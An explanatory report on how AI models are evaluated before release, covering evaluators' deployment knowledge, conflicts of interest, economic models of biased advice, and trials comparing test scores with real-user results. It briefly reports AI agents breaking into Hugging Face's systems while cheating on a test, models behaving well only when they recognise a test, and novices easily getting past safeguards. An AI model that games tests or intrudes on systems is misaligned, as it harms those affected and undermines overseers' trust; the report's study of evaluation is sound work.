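# Deployment knowledge and conflicts of interest in the evaluation of AI model risks

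## Who evaluates AI models before release, and the two questions about them

Before an AI company releases a new model, it runs tests, called evaluations, for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Some measure what the model can do, such as break into a computer network or coach a beginner through laboratory work with a virus. Others check for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying to a user, or test the company's safeguards around the model. An evaluator is a person or organisation that runs these tests and reports on the risks. Some evaluators work for the company that built the model, and others for consultancies, nonprofits, universities or governments.

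Evaluators differ in how much they know about how people use a model, and in how much they or whoever pays them gain from its release. The first question is whether knowledge of real use makes an evaluator better at judging risk. The second is whether commercial ties make an evaluator less willing to report something that could delay a release.

### From training to release

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) takes months, and the developer saves versions of it, called checkpoints, along the way. The developer's staff test early checkpoints, adjust the training or the safeguards, and test again. They often also use the model inside the company to write software or run experiments well before customers get it, which is called internal deployment.

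The company's safety policy determines what the staff test for. The *Preparedness Framework* of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in AI self-improvement.

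OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of outside work. Independent laboratories apply their own methods to an early checkpoint, sometimes to a version with fewer safeguards. Reviewers check the company's methods and results without repeating the experiments. Subject experts try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a structured survey. Outsiders are usually brought in late. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, says that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, suggests that two weeks is enough for a light round of automated tests and little else. The institute allows one to two weeks for that round,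 including quality checks and a report, another one to two weeks for tests that involve manual work, and several weeks for full probing by experts or for trials with human participants.

Governments sometimes intervene before a model's release. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, gave access first to a small group of partners.

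The developer decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. Company leadership then accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring. No third-party evaluator has a vote in this process, so an outsider's finding can stop a release only if it persuades someone inside the company or embarrasses them once it is public.

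When a developer releases a model, it also writes and publishes a system card that describes the tests, risks and safeguards. Most outsiders learn about the tests from this document, but NPR found that it sometimes gives few details of how the testers reached their results.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Internal evaluators are the developer's own employees. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it published their conclusions in its *System Card* (2026). They found that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, and that it showed no new worrying signs in its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intends.

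A contracted firm does the same sort of work for a fee. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the project. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay for the project itself but concedes that pooled or government money would be better.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best-known nonprofit that takes no fee from the developers it assesses. Six of its employees now have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, with internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A nonprofit can still take payment from a developer, though. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and only some decline.

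The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release for misuse in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, for effects on society, for the ability to act without human oversight, and for weak safeguards.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares government institutes and companies as designers of evaluations. Government institutes are independent and can use classified information, though at considerable public cost. Companies offer expertise at low cost, but they have a conflict of interest and face weaker outside oversight. The paper covers who should design evaluations rather than who should run them, though it notes that the two jobs overlap, because interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how colleagues built the test.

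### What there is to know about a model's use

Deployment knowledge is knowledge of who uses a model, what they use it for, with which tools and safeguards, and what goes wrong. It has three parts, and an evaluator can have one without the others.

One part of deployment knowledge is knowing who uses the model, what they ask, how they phrase it, and where the answers do harm. The developer holds the usage records, so its own evaluators are the most likely to have seen them, although a virologist on staff may never have looked. External evaluators mostly have to infer how people use the model. The AI Security Institute runs studies in which people attempt a task with and without AI help. It also suggests taking test prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users when the concern is an inexperienced attacker. Even METR's team inside Anthropic may not see customer data. Before a release,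 nobody has records of how the public uses the new model, so internal evaluators' advantage comes from what they know about earlier models.

Another part of deployment knowledge is how the developer has built the product around the model. The same model can carry different risks with a web search tool, with permission to run code, or behind a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. The AI Security Institute lists adding new tools, accepting longer inputs and letting customers train the model further among the changes after release that should prompt new tests. Internal evaluators can ask the engineers about this. A contracted firm that also installs the model for business clients knows the product from the customer's side. Nonprofits and government institutes see only what the developer lets them see. OpenAI by default provides the model in the form it plans to release, and gives deeper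 access where a test requires it.

The remaining part is knowledge of how the developer uses the model in its own work. Until recently, hardly anyone outside the companies had this knowledge. Its importance became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. No customer was involved, so an evaluator who knew only the public product would have had no reason to examine internal use. Third parties have begun to acquire this knowledge case by case. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees.

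### What an evaluator stands to gain or lose

A conflict of interest is a stake that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one finding to another. An evaluator can have one without being dishonest or even aware of it.

Internal evaluators have the most direct financial ties to the developer, through salary and equity. An employee with shares loses money if a bad finding delays a profitable model. For third parties, the obvious stake is the fee. OpenAI states that it never makes payment contingent on results, which rules out the crudest form of the problem, but evaluators may still hope for another contract. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an organisation that depends on continuous demand from the companies it assesses has an incentive to produce favourable assessments to keep its customers.

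An evaluator that declines AI companies' money still depends on them for access. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and no law requires the developer to do so. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR wrote that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." The AI Security Institute describes third-party evaluators as free of conflicts of interest. As a government body, it has a good claim to be free of conflicts over pay and equity, but its tests before release still depend on the companies' cooperation.

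The hardest conflicts of interest to remove come from people's careers. The field consists of a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before he advised the British government on AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. An evaluator who hopes to work at a laboratory has a reason to be agreeable to it. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on these. Laboratory employees also have careers to protect. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired three staff members in October 2026, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive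 information.

### Not looking, not seeing, not telling

When an evaluation misses a serious problem, one of three things has happened, and people who argue about bias often run them together.

The evaluator may have missed a problem because the tests, hours and model version chosen for the evaluation did not cover it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model, reduced the scope of its assessment and received four days. According to the standard under which it disclosed this, at least 20 are often necessary. Even if SecureBio had no wish to please anyone, it did less testing.

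An evaluator can also test for a fault and miss it. The test may be too unlike real use to bring out the fault, or the model may recognise the test and behave well while it lasts. A stake in the outcome can have an effect here too, when an evaluator faced with an ambiguous result settles in good faith on the interpretation that suits them.

Finally, the evaluator may have seen the problem but not told anyone who could act on it. This includes leaving a result out, softening it until it no longer causes alarm, or sending it after the decision. Publication is a separate matter, since an evaluator can fully warn the company's leadership and still lack the right to tell the public.

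The detection rate is the probability that an evaluator looks for and notices a serious problem that exists. The reporting rate is the probability that an evaluator who has noticed a problem reports it to those who can act. Multiplying the two rates gives the probability that a serious problem leads to a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider detects 70 per cent of serious problems and reports half of those, while an outsider detects 30 per cent and reports 95 per cent of those. The insider would then give warning of 35 per cent of serious problems and the outsider 28.5 per cent. Both would fail to warn of most serious problems, but they need different remedies. More information would help the outsider, who reports almost everything they detect, but would do little for the insider, who needs protection or to be paid by someone else. A report that lists no serious problems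 looks the same whether the model was safe, the evaluator missed a problem, or the evaluator kept quiet about one.

The two questions belong together because the people who know most about a model's use tend to be those who depend most on its release. The same relationship gives them both the knowledge and the stake. A developer's employees learn how their colleagues use a model by working there. Accenture, a contractor, has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted, and promotes the company's tools to other businesses. That work is a good way to learn how businesses use Claude, but it also gives Accenture a reason to want Claude to sell. Knowledge and stake do not always occur together. A government institute, for example, may know more than any developer about the people who would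 misuse a model and have no stake in its release.

### Three positions

One view is that insiders are the best judges of a model's risks, and developers argue this most plainly for tests that need their own infrastructure. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone could download and retrain, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them to reach the High level in biology or cyberattack. Its staff did the retraining themselves and asked outsiders to review the work, on the ground that few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure and skill to do it. Thurnherr and colleagues agree that much of the expertise and data sits in the private sector. OpenAI still values outside assessment as a guard against "self-confirmation", and the reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. Developers' infrastructure and skill are strong reasons to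 think they are able to run such tests, but not that they will report an unwelcome result.

Others trust only outside evaluators, and they define "outside" strictly. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered conflicted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) applies similar reasoning to OpenAI, which has the final say on much of what its new assessors may investigate. People who hold this view have to explain how a true outsider would learn enough. The AI Security Institute, one of the most independent evaluators, warns that its automated tests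 do not mirror real use and considers the science too young to certify any system as safe.

Since the Hugging Face break-in, the view that has gained the most ground is that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluator itself, adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own, using evaluators who hold no equity in it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision,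 in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any observer, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot dismiss its examiners. The more than 100 researchers and practitioners who signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) support embedding on condition that evaluators keep editorial control and are protected from retaliation. In the invented numbers above, an outsider with the insider's knowledge would deliver a warning in about two cases out of three, provided the reporting rate stayed at 95 per cent. If months of working inside the company lowered that rate to the insider's 50 per cent, embedded evaluators would do no better than the company's own staff.

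## What theory predicts about informed and interested evaluators

The case for embedding outsiders in AI companies assumes that knowing how a model is used raises an evaluator's detection rate and that independence protects the reporting rate. Theoretical support for the first assumption comes from a debate among AI researchers over where a model's risk lies, and support for the second comes from economists' work on biased advisers since the early 1980s.

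### Why risk depends on the setting

The harm in a phishing email lies in the page it links to, which the language model writing the email has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a criminal's request for such an email looks just like a marketer's, so a model can't reliably refuse the criminal without also refusing the marketer. They conclude that we can meaningfully ask whether a model is safe only in a specified setting, which includes the user's other resources and the defences between the model's output and a victim. They think email scanners and lists of malicious sites work better against phishing than anything inside the model.

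Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about tests for biological risk. An early OpenAI study compared how well people found dangerous information with a language model and with the internet alone. They object that finding information is the easy part, because an attacker also needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment, and the study did not test whether AI helps with those. An evaluator who knew how such an attack proceeds would have tested a different step.

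Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they accept that it applies less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any setting. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, objects to the blanket claim and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings. For an evaluator, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. A tendency to cheat may come entirely from a model's training, but it matters far more in an agent that can run code for hours than in a chatbot that answers trivia.

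*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from attackers to ordinary users. Most standard tests of generative models pair one question with one answer. These tests can show whether the answer is accurate or offensive, but not what people do with it, and they can miss failures that appear only in deployment or over a long period. As a position paper, it gives reasons to expect a gap between test results and what happens in deployment, but does not measure one.

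Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, give the example of a rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. The software affects hiring through its scores and through the order in which a busy recruiter sees the applications, because the recruiter may take the names at the top. A test of the scores alone would miss the effect of the order. Holmes and colleagues add that documents seldom capture time pressure or informal workarounds, and that evaluators usually have to ask the people who do the work. A developer's usage records would omit much of this information.

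### The mix of uses

If a model's uses are sorted into kinds, its overall failure rate is the sum of q × f over all the kinds, where q is the share of uses that belong to a kind and f is the probability that a use of that kind fails. Multiplying this rate by the total number of uses gives the expected number of failures.

A hypothetical model fails on 0.1 per cent of short questions and 5 per cent of long agent tasks. An evaluator whose tests are 90 per cent short questions and 10 per cent agent tasks would predict an overall failure rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59 per cent. If customers divide their use evenly between the two, the actual rate is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5%, or 2.55 per cent. Over a million uses, that means 25,500 failures instead of the predicted 5,900. The evaluator measured both failure rates correctly but underestimated the overall rate by a factor of more than four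 because its tests did not match how customers use the model.

An outside evaluator without usage records can partly avoid this error by publishing a separate failure rate for each kind of use. Anyone who knows how common each kind is in practice can then calculate the overall failure rate. But this works only for the kinds of use the evaluator tested, and only if the model had the same tools and safeguards in the test as in the product.

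Knowing the mix also helps an evaluator decide where to spend limited time. Out of 1,000 tests in the 90/10 mix, only 100 are agent tasks. The evaluator should expect five failures among them but could easily see anywhere from two to nine, which would put the estimated failure rate between 2 and 9 per cent. With 500 agent tasks, the estimate would usually fall between 3 and 7 per cent.

The choice of tests can also change the models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six developers whose customers choose partly by test scores. On average the tests gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did, and late in a run they gave less weight to safety. Developers learned from their scores which skills the tests rewarded and invested in those skills, which opened gaps between a model's scores and its customers' satisfaction. Keeping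 the test questions and their weights private narrowed the gap on most tests but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues built the difference in weights into the simulation and treat the results as hypotheses, so the simulation shows how a gap could arise but not how large it is in practice.

### Where past use misleads

Records of how people used older models can mislead, because people give a more capable model work that they would not have trusted its predecessor to do. Suppose customers used the invented model's predecessor for agent tasks only 10 per cent of the time, but use the new model for them half the time. An evaluator who weighted the tests by last year's records would arrive at 0.59 per cent, the error that the records were supposed to prevent. A price cut or a move from a limited preview to general release can have a similar effect by bringing in people with different habits.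 The records also contain no information about the use of a capability that no earlier model had.

The calculation also doesn't hold for attackers, who look for the kind of use that fails most often and repeat it. If a safeguard fails on 5 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting through. An average over all customers would hide this. Records of misuse also contain only the attempts that somebody noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want testers to build the strongest attacks they can, as an early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do.

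Theory therefore predicts that deployment knowledge helps most with frequent failures in familiar kinds of use. It should help least with rare catastrophes, new abilities and skilled adversaries, which are the main focus of companies' safety policies.

### How a stake makes reports vaguer

An evaluator who understands a risk may still prefer not to describe it exactly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows a fact and a decision-maker who has only the expert's word for it. Economists call this cheap talk because the expert faces no direct penalty for sending any message, true or false.

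*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) sets out the standard version, in which the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In AI evaluation, 0 can stand for a model that nobody should release and 1 for a model that is safe to give to everyone. The decision-maker wants the breadth of the release to equal this number. The expert wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual breadth and the breadth they wanted.

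Suppose the bias b is 0.1 and the decision-maker believes whatever number the expert gives. An expert who knows that the true value is 0.5 will then say 0.6. A decision-maker who knows about the bias will subtract 0.1, which gives the expert a reason to add more, and so on. The expert therefore cannot credibly report an exact number, but can credibly say whether it is below or above 0.3, and nothing more precise. If the expert says "below", the decision-maker chooses the middle of that range, 0.15, and if the expert says "above", the decision-maker chooses 0.65. An expert who knows that the number is exactly 0.3 would like a release of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has no preference between the messages. With any lower number the expert prefers the result of saying "below", and with any higher number the result of saying "above", so the expert has no reason to lie.

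The table gives the most informative reports possible at several levels of bias. The last two columns show the decision-maker's average loss when the expert only advises and when the expert decides.

| Bias (b) | What the expert can credibly report | Loss if the expert advises | Loss if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
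| 0.10 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 |

As the bias grows, the expert warns about fewer models. At a bias of 0.2, only the worst tenth get a warning, and once the bias reaches 1/4, the expert's advice is uninformative. A warning from an expert who favours release narrows the possibilities much more than reassurance does, because reassurance covers everything from mediocre to excellent models.

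The decision-maker in this model is never fooled, because they know the size of the expert's bias and interpret each message accordingly. But the bias reduces how much information the expert can convey, which leaves both of them worse off. Readers of a real system card seldom know how biased its authors are, so they may be misled as well as less informed.

In cheap talk models, nobody can check the expert's claims. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, also describes the opposite case, in which an expert can withhold evidence but cannot lie. If every expert wants to look as good as possible, the one with the best evidence shows it. The expert with the next best evidence then shows it too, to avoid being grouped with those who have worse evidence. This continues until people assume that any expert who shows nothing has the worst evidence. Sobel notes that some claims can be proved in only one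 direction, as when a pianist can prove that she plays at least this well but not that she plays no better.

AI evaluators are in a similar position. A transcript can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but not that it can't. The evidence that outsiders can check is therefore mostly evidence of danger, which an evaluator with a stake in the release would rather withhold. An evaluator's silence doesn't prove that it is hiding something, because it may simply have found nothing. Requiring evaluators to list every test they ran, with its result, would make silence easier to interpret. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers situations between the two cases, where an expert can misreport but is worse off for doing so, like an evaluator who risks exposure later.

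Consulting a second expert is another remedy. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, finds that a decision-maker benefits from consulting experts with small, opposite biases, although even they do not reveal everything. In AI evaluation, an evaluator whose reputation or funding depends on finding danger would have a bias opposite to the developer's. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer that third parties, rather than developers, test for misuse, but they also warn about this bias, noting that until recently much of the evidence on biological risk came from groups with a few like-minded funders.

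### When to let the biased expert decide

When a biased expert's advice is vague, the decision-maker may do better to let the expert decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that this holds as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. The expert then errs only by the amount of their bias, because they can act on everything they know, which they would convey only imprecisely as an adviser. In the table, when the expert's bias is 0.1, the decision-maker's loss is 0.031 if the expert advises and 0.010 if the expert decides. Once the bias exceeds about 0.29, the decision-maker does better to decide alone, even with no information. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

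This is the best theoretical argument for leaving release decisions to developers, who know the most, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The standard model assumes that releasing a dangerous model too widely does no more harm than restricting a safe one by the same amount. If the first error could kill people and the second only delays a product, even a modest bias towards release becomes very harmful. The standard model also assumes that the decision is a matter of degree. *Accept or Reject* studies yes-or-no decisions, where an uninformed decision-maker gets the same outcome by taking an expert's advice as by letting the expert decide. Either way, a more biased expert gets more bad projects accepted. Dessein's result therefore applies better to decisions such as how many customers should get early access than to whether a model should be released at all.

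Dessein's expert also already has the information, whereas in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* the expert chooses what to find out. An expert with the power to decide gathers information that serves their own interests and acts on it. An expert who has to persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount self-serving advice, which in some circumstances leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both.

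### What a clean report is worth

Suppose an evaluator reports no serious problem. How likely is it that the model has one anyway? Let p be the probability of a serious problem before the evaluation, d the detection rate and r the reporting rate, and suppose for now that the evaluator never raises a false alarm. A model with a problem gets a clean report with probability 1 − dr, and a model without one always gets a clean report. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a problem after a clean report is

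p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + 1 − p].

In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, so p is 0.2. An insider notices 160 of the 200 problems and reports 96. The other 104 faulty models get a clean report along with the 800 sound ones, so 104 of the 904 clean reports, or 11.5 per cent, are wrong.

| Evaluator | Detection rate (d) | Reporting rate (r) | Problems reported, out of 200 | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
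|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.80 | 0.60 | 96 | 11.5% |
| Outsider | 0.50 | 0.98 | 98 | 11.3% |
| Embedded outsider | 0.75 | 0.90 | 135 | 7.5% |

A clean report from the insider is almost as informative as one from the outsider, although the insider conceals a great deal and the outsider overlooks a great deal. Either report lowers the estimated risk from 20 per cent to just over 11 per cent. If both evaluators were perfectly candid, the insider's report would lower it to 4.8 per cent, but the outsider's would lower it only to 11.1 per cent. The embedded outsider does better than either because they know much more than the outsider and are only slightly less candid. They lose that advantage if they report less than about 65 per cent of the problems they find.

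A developer could also use both the insider and the outsider. If their failures were independent, only about 27 per cent of problems would go unreported by both, and the chance of a problem after two clean reports would fall to 6.2 per cent, which is lower than with the embedded outsider alone. If the insider warned only of problems that the outsider also reported, the insider's report would add nothing. The actual benefit probably lies between these two cases, since some problems are hard for everyone to see.

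The risk that remains after the insider's clean report also depends on the starting probability, p. It is 2.7 per cent if p is 0.05 and 34 per cent if p is 0.5. A developer and a critic who start from different values of p can therefore agree completely about an evaluator and still draw opposite conclusions from the same report.

The formula holds even when detection and reporting are linked, provided that r is the reporting rate for the problems this evaluator notices. But we can't then assume that one rate will stay the same when the other changes. Suppose inside access lets the outsider notice 75 per cent of problems instead of 50, but the additional ones would embarrass the company and the outsider reports only a fifth of them. The overall reporting rate then falls from 98 to 72 per cent, and a clean report leaves a risk of 10.3 per cent rather than 7.5.

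A stake can also reduce detection without affecting reporting. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), a biased expert has to pay for information and chooses how much to acquire. The expert reports everything they learn, because they would not pay for details they would only hide. An evaluator who behaved this way would report every finding, but their bias would still affect the results through the tests they chose not to run. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this motive to developers. In their view, a developer that built the strongest possible attack with its own model might have to admit to releasing something it could not make safe, so it does better "to not find out in the first place". An experiment that gave evaluators a finding and measured whether they reported it would miss this bias.

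False alarms barely affect the reliability of clean reports, but they make warnings much less reliable. Suppose the outsider wrongly raises the alarm over 10 per cent of sound models. The chance of a problem after a clean report rises only from 11.3 to 12.4 per cent. But the outsider issues 80 false warnings alongside 98 true ones, so a warning is right only 55 per cent of the time, and a company that acted on every warning would delay 80 sound models. Deployment knowledge can help with this too, because an evaluator who knows that a filter in the product already blocks a dangerous answer will not report that answer as a serious problem. An outsider without that knowledge may make honest mistakes that lead the company to ignore its warnings.

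## Trials that compare test results with results among real users

Weighting a model's test results by how people use it gives the right overall failure rate only if the model fails as often with real users as it did in the test. Since late 2024, researchers have checked this in medicine, biology and software by comparing models' test scores with what people achieved using the models or how people judged the models' work.

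### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford gave three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) scenarios in which doctors described ten medical conditions. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, on their own the chatbots identified the condition 95 per cent of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor, just over 56 per cent of the time.

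The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use either one of the chatbots or their usual method, which for most was a search engine. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that people with a chatbot identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often, but identified a relevant condition more often, in more than 40 per cent of cases.

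The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the drop. People didn't know what information the chatbot needed, small changes in wording led to very different answers, and people struggled to tell the good advice from the bad when answers contained both. Science News describes two volunteers who gave GPT-4o symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain. One wrote that they had suddenly developed "the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised them to get help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room, advice that could be fatal to a patient with this bleeding.

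A tester who gives the model a doctor's complete description will never see this failure. Tests built from recorded conversations could include both wordings, but they wouldn't show what people do with the answer. Some volunteers ignored a correct diagnosis. The test without users therefore overstated the chatbots' benefit and missed much of the risk of false reassurance. The volunteers were acting out scenarios rather than worrying about their own health, and the chatbots date from 2024. Mahdi thinks more medical knowledge would hardly have helped, since the chatbots already had nearly all they needed. A newer model might do better by asking the right follow-up questions.

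### Novices in a biology laboratory

For biological weapons, a gap between test scores and what people achieve has the opposite meaning, because a model is less dangerous than it looks if beginners get less out of it than its scores suggest. The scores were alarming. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

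*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps a beginner in the laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

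The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) achieved this. Nine successes are too few to show much, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 40 per cent would succeed with models and 19 per cent without.

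Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models of mid-2025 may therefore have given novices modest help or none, but a very large effect is unlikely.

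The participants' records contain some clues about what went wrong. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly, and a novice may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Of the participants with access to models, 40 per cent never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

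Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based biology problems instead of laboratory work. The study had 57 participants, ten of them with no science background, and again used models from the first half of 2025. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so an evaluator who relied on those safeguards to stop beginners would have been wrong.

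The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices using models scored 25 per cent. Novices using models did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but a few participants had found those questions online. Novices thus seem to lose some of a model's knowledge when they question it, and more when they try to apply its answers in the laboratory. The laboratory and computer studies used different people and tasks, so we can't work out the size of each loss from their results.

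In mid-2025, test scores probably overstated how much a model would help a novice make a virus. They may have been a better guide to the danger from trained biologists, who can spot a wrong sequence and ask more precise questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than an attacker's, but they also lacked the specialised biology tools that have appeared since.

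The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, partly funded the laboratory trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. This creates a possible conflict of interest, because a finding that models give novices little help suits the Forum's members. But the researchers registered the main outcome before the participants started work, and an independent statistician assigned people to groups, which left little room to adjust the main result.

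Mahdi wants AI systems to go through trials with real users before release, as new medicines do. An eight-week laboratory trial would not fit into the 10 to 14 days that outside evaluators often get. As an alternative, Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose large standing panels of remote participants who would carry out tasks with commercial AI products and describe how they used them, worked around them or gave up. For dangerous subjects, the panels would work on harmless substitute tasks. This could give outsiders some knowledge of how people use these products without needing a developer's records, but the proposal has no results yet.

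### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automated test results for AI-written software fixes with project maintainers' judgments of the same fixes. The fixes were for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, in which a program grades each proposed fix by running tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the fixes had passed the automated grader. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each fix into the project, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

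To see how consistent such judgements are, METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so that a model whose fixes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated grader's. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. Some of these left the original problem unsolved or broke other code, and others worked but ignored the project's standards.

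Of the studies here, METR's comes closest to testing evaluators who know the setting. Maintainers know which other parts of the project a change might break and what later readers of the code will expect. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so their pay did not depend on whether they accepted a fix.

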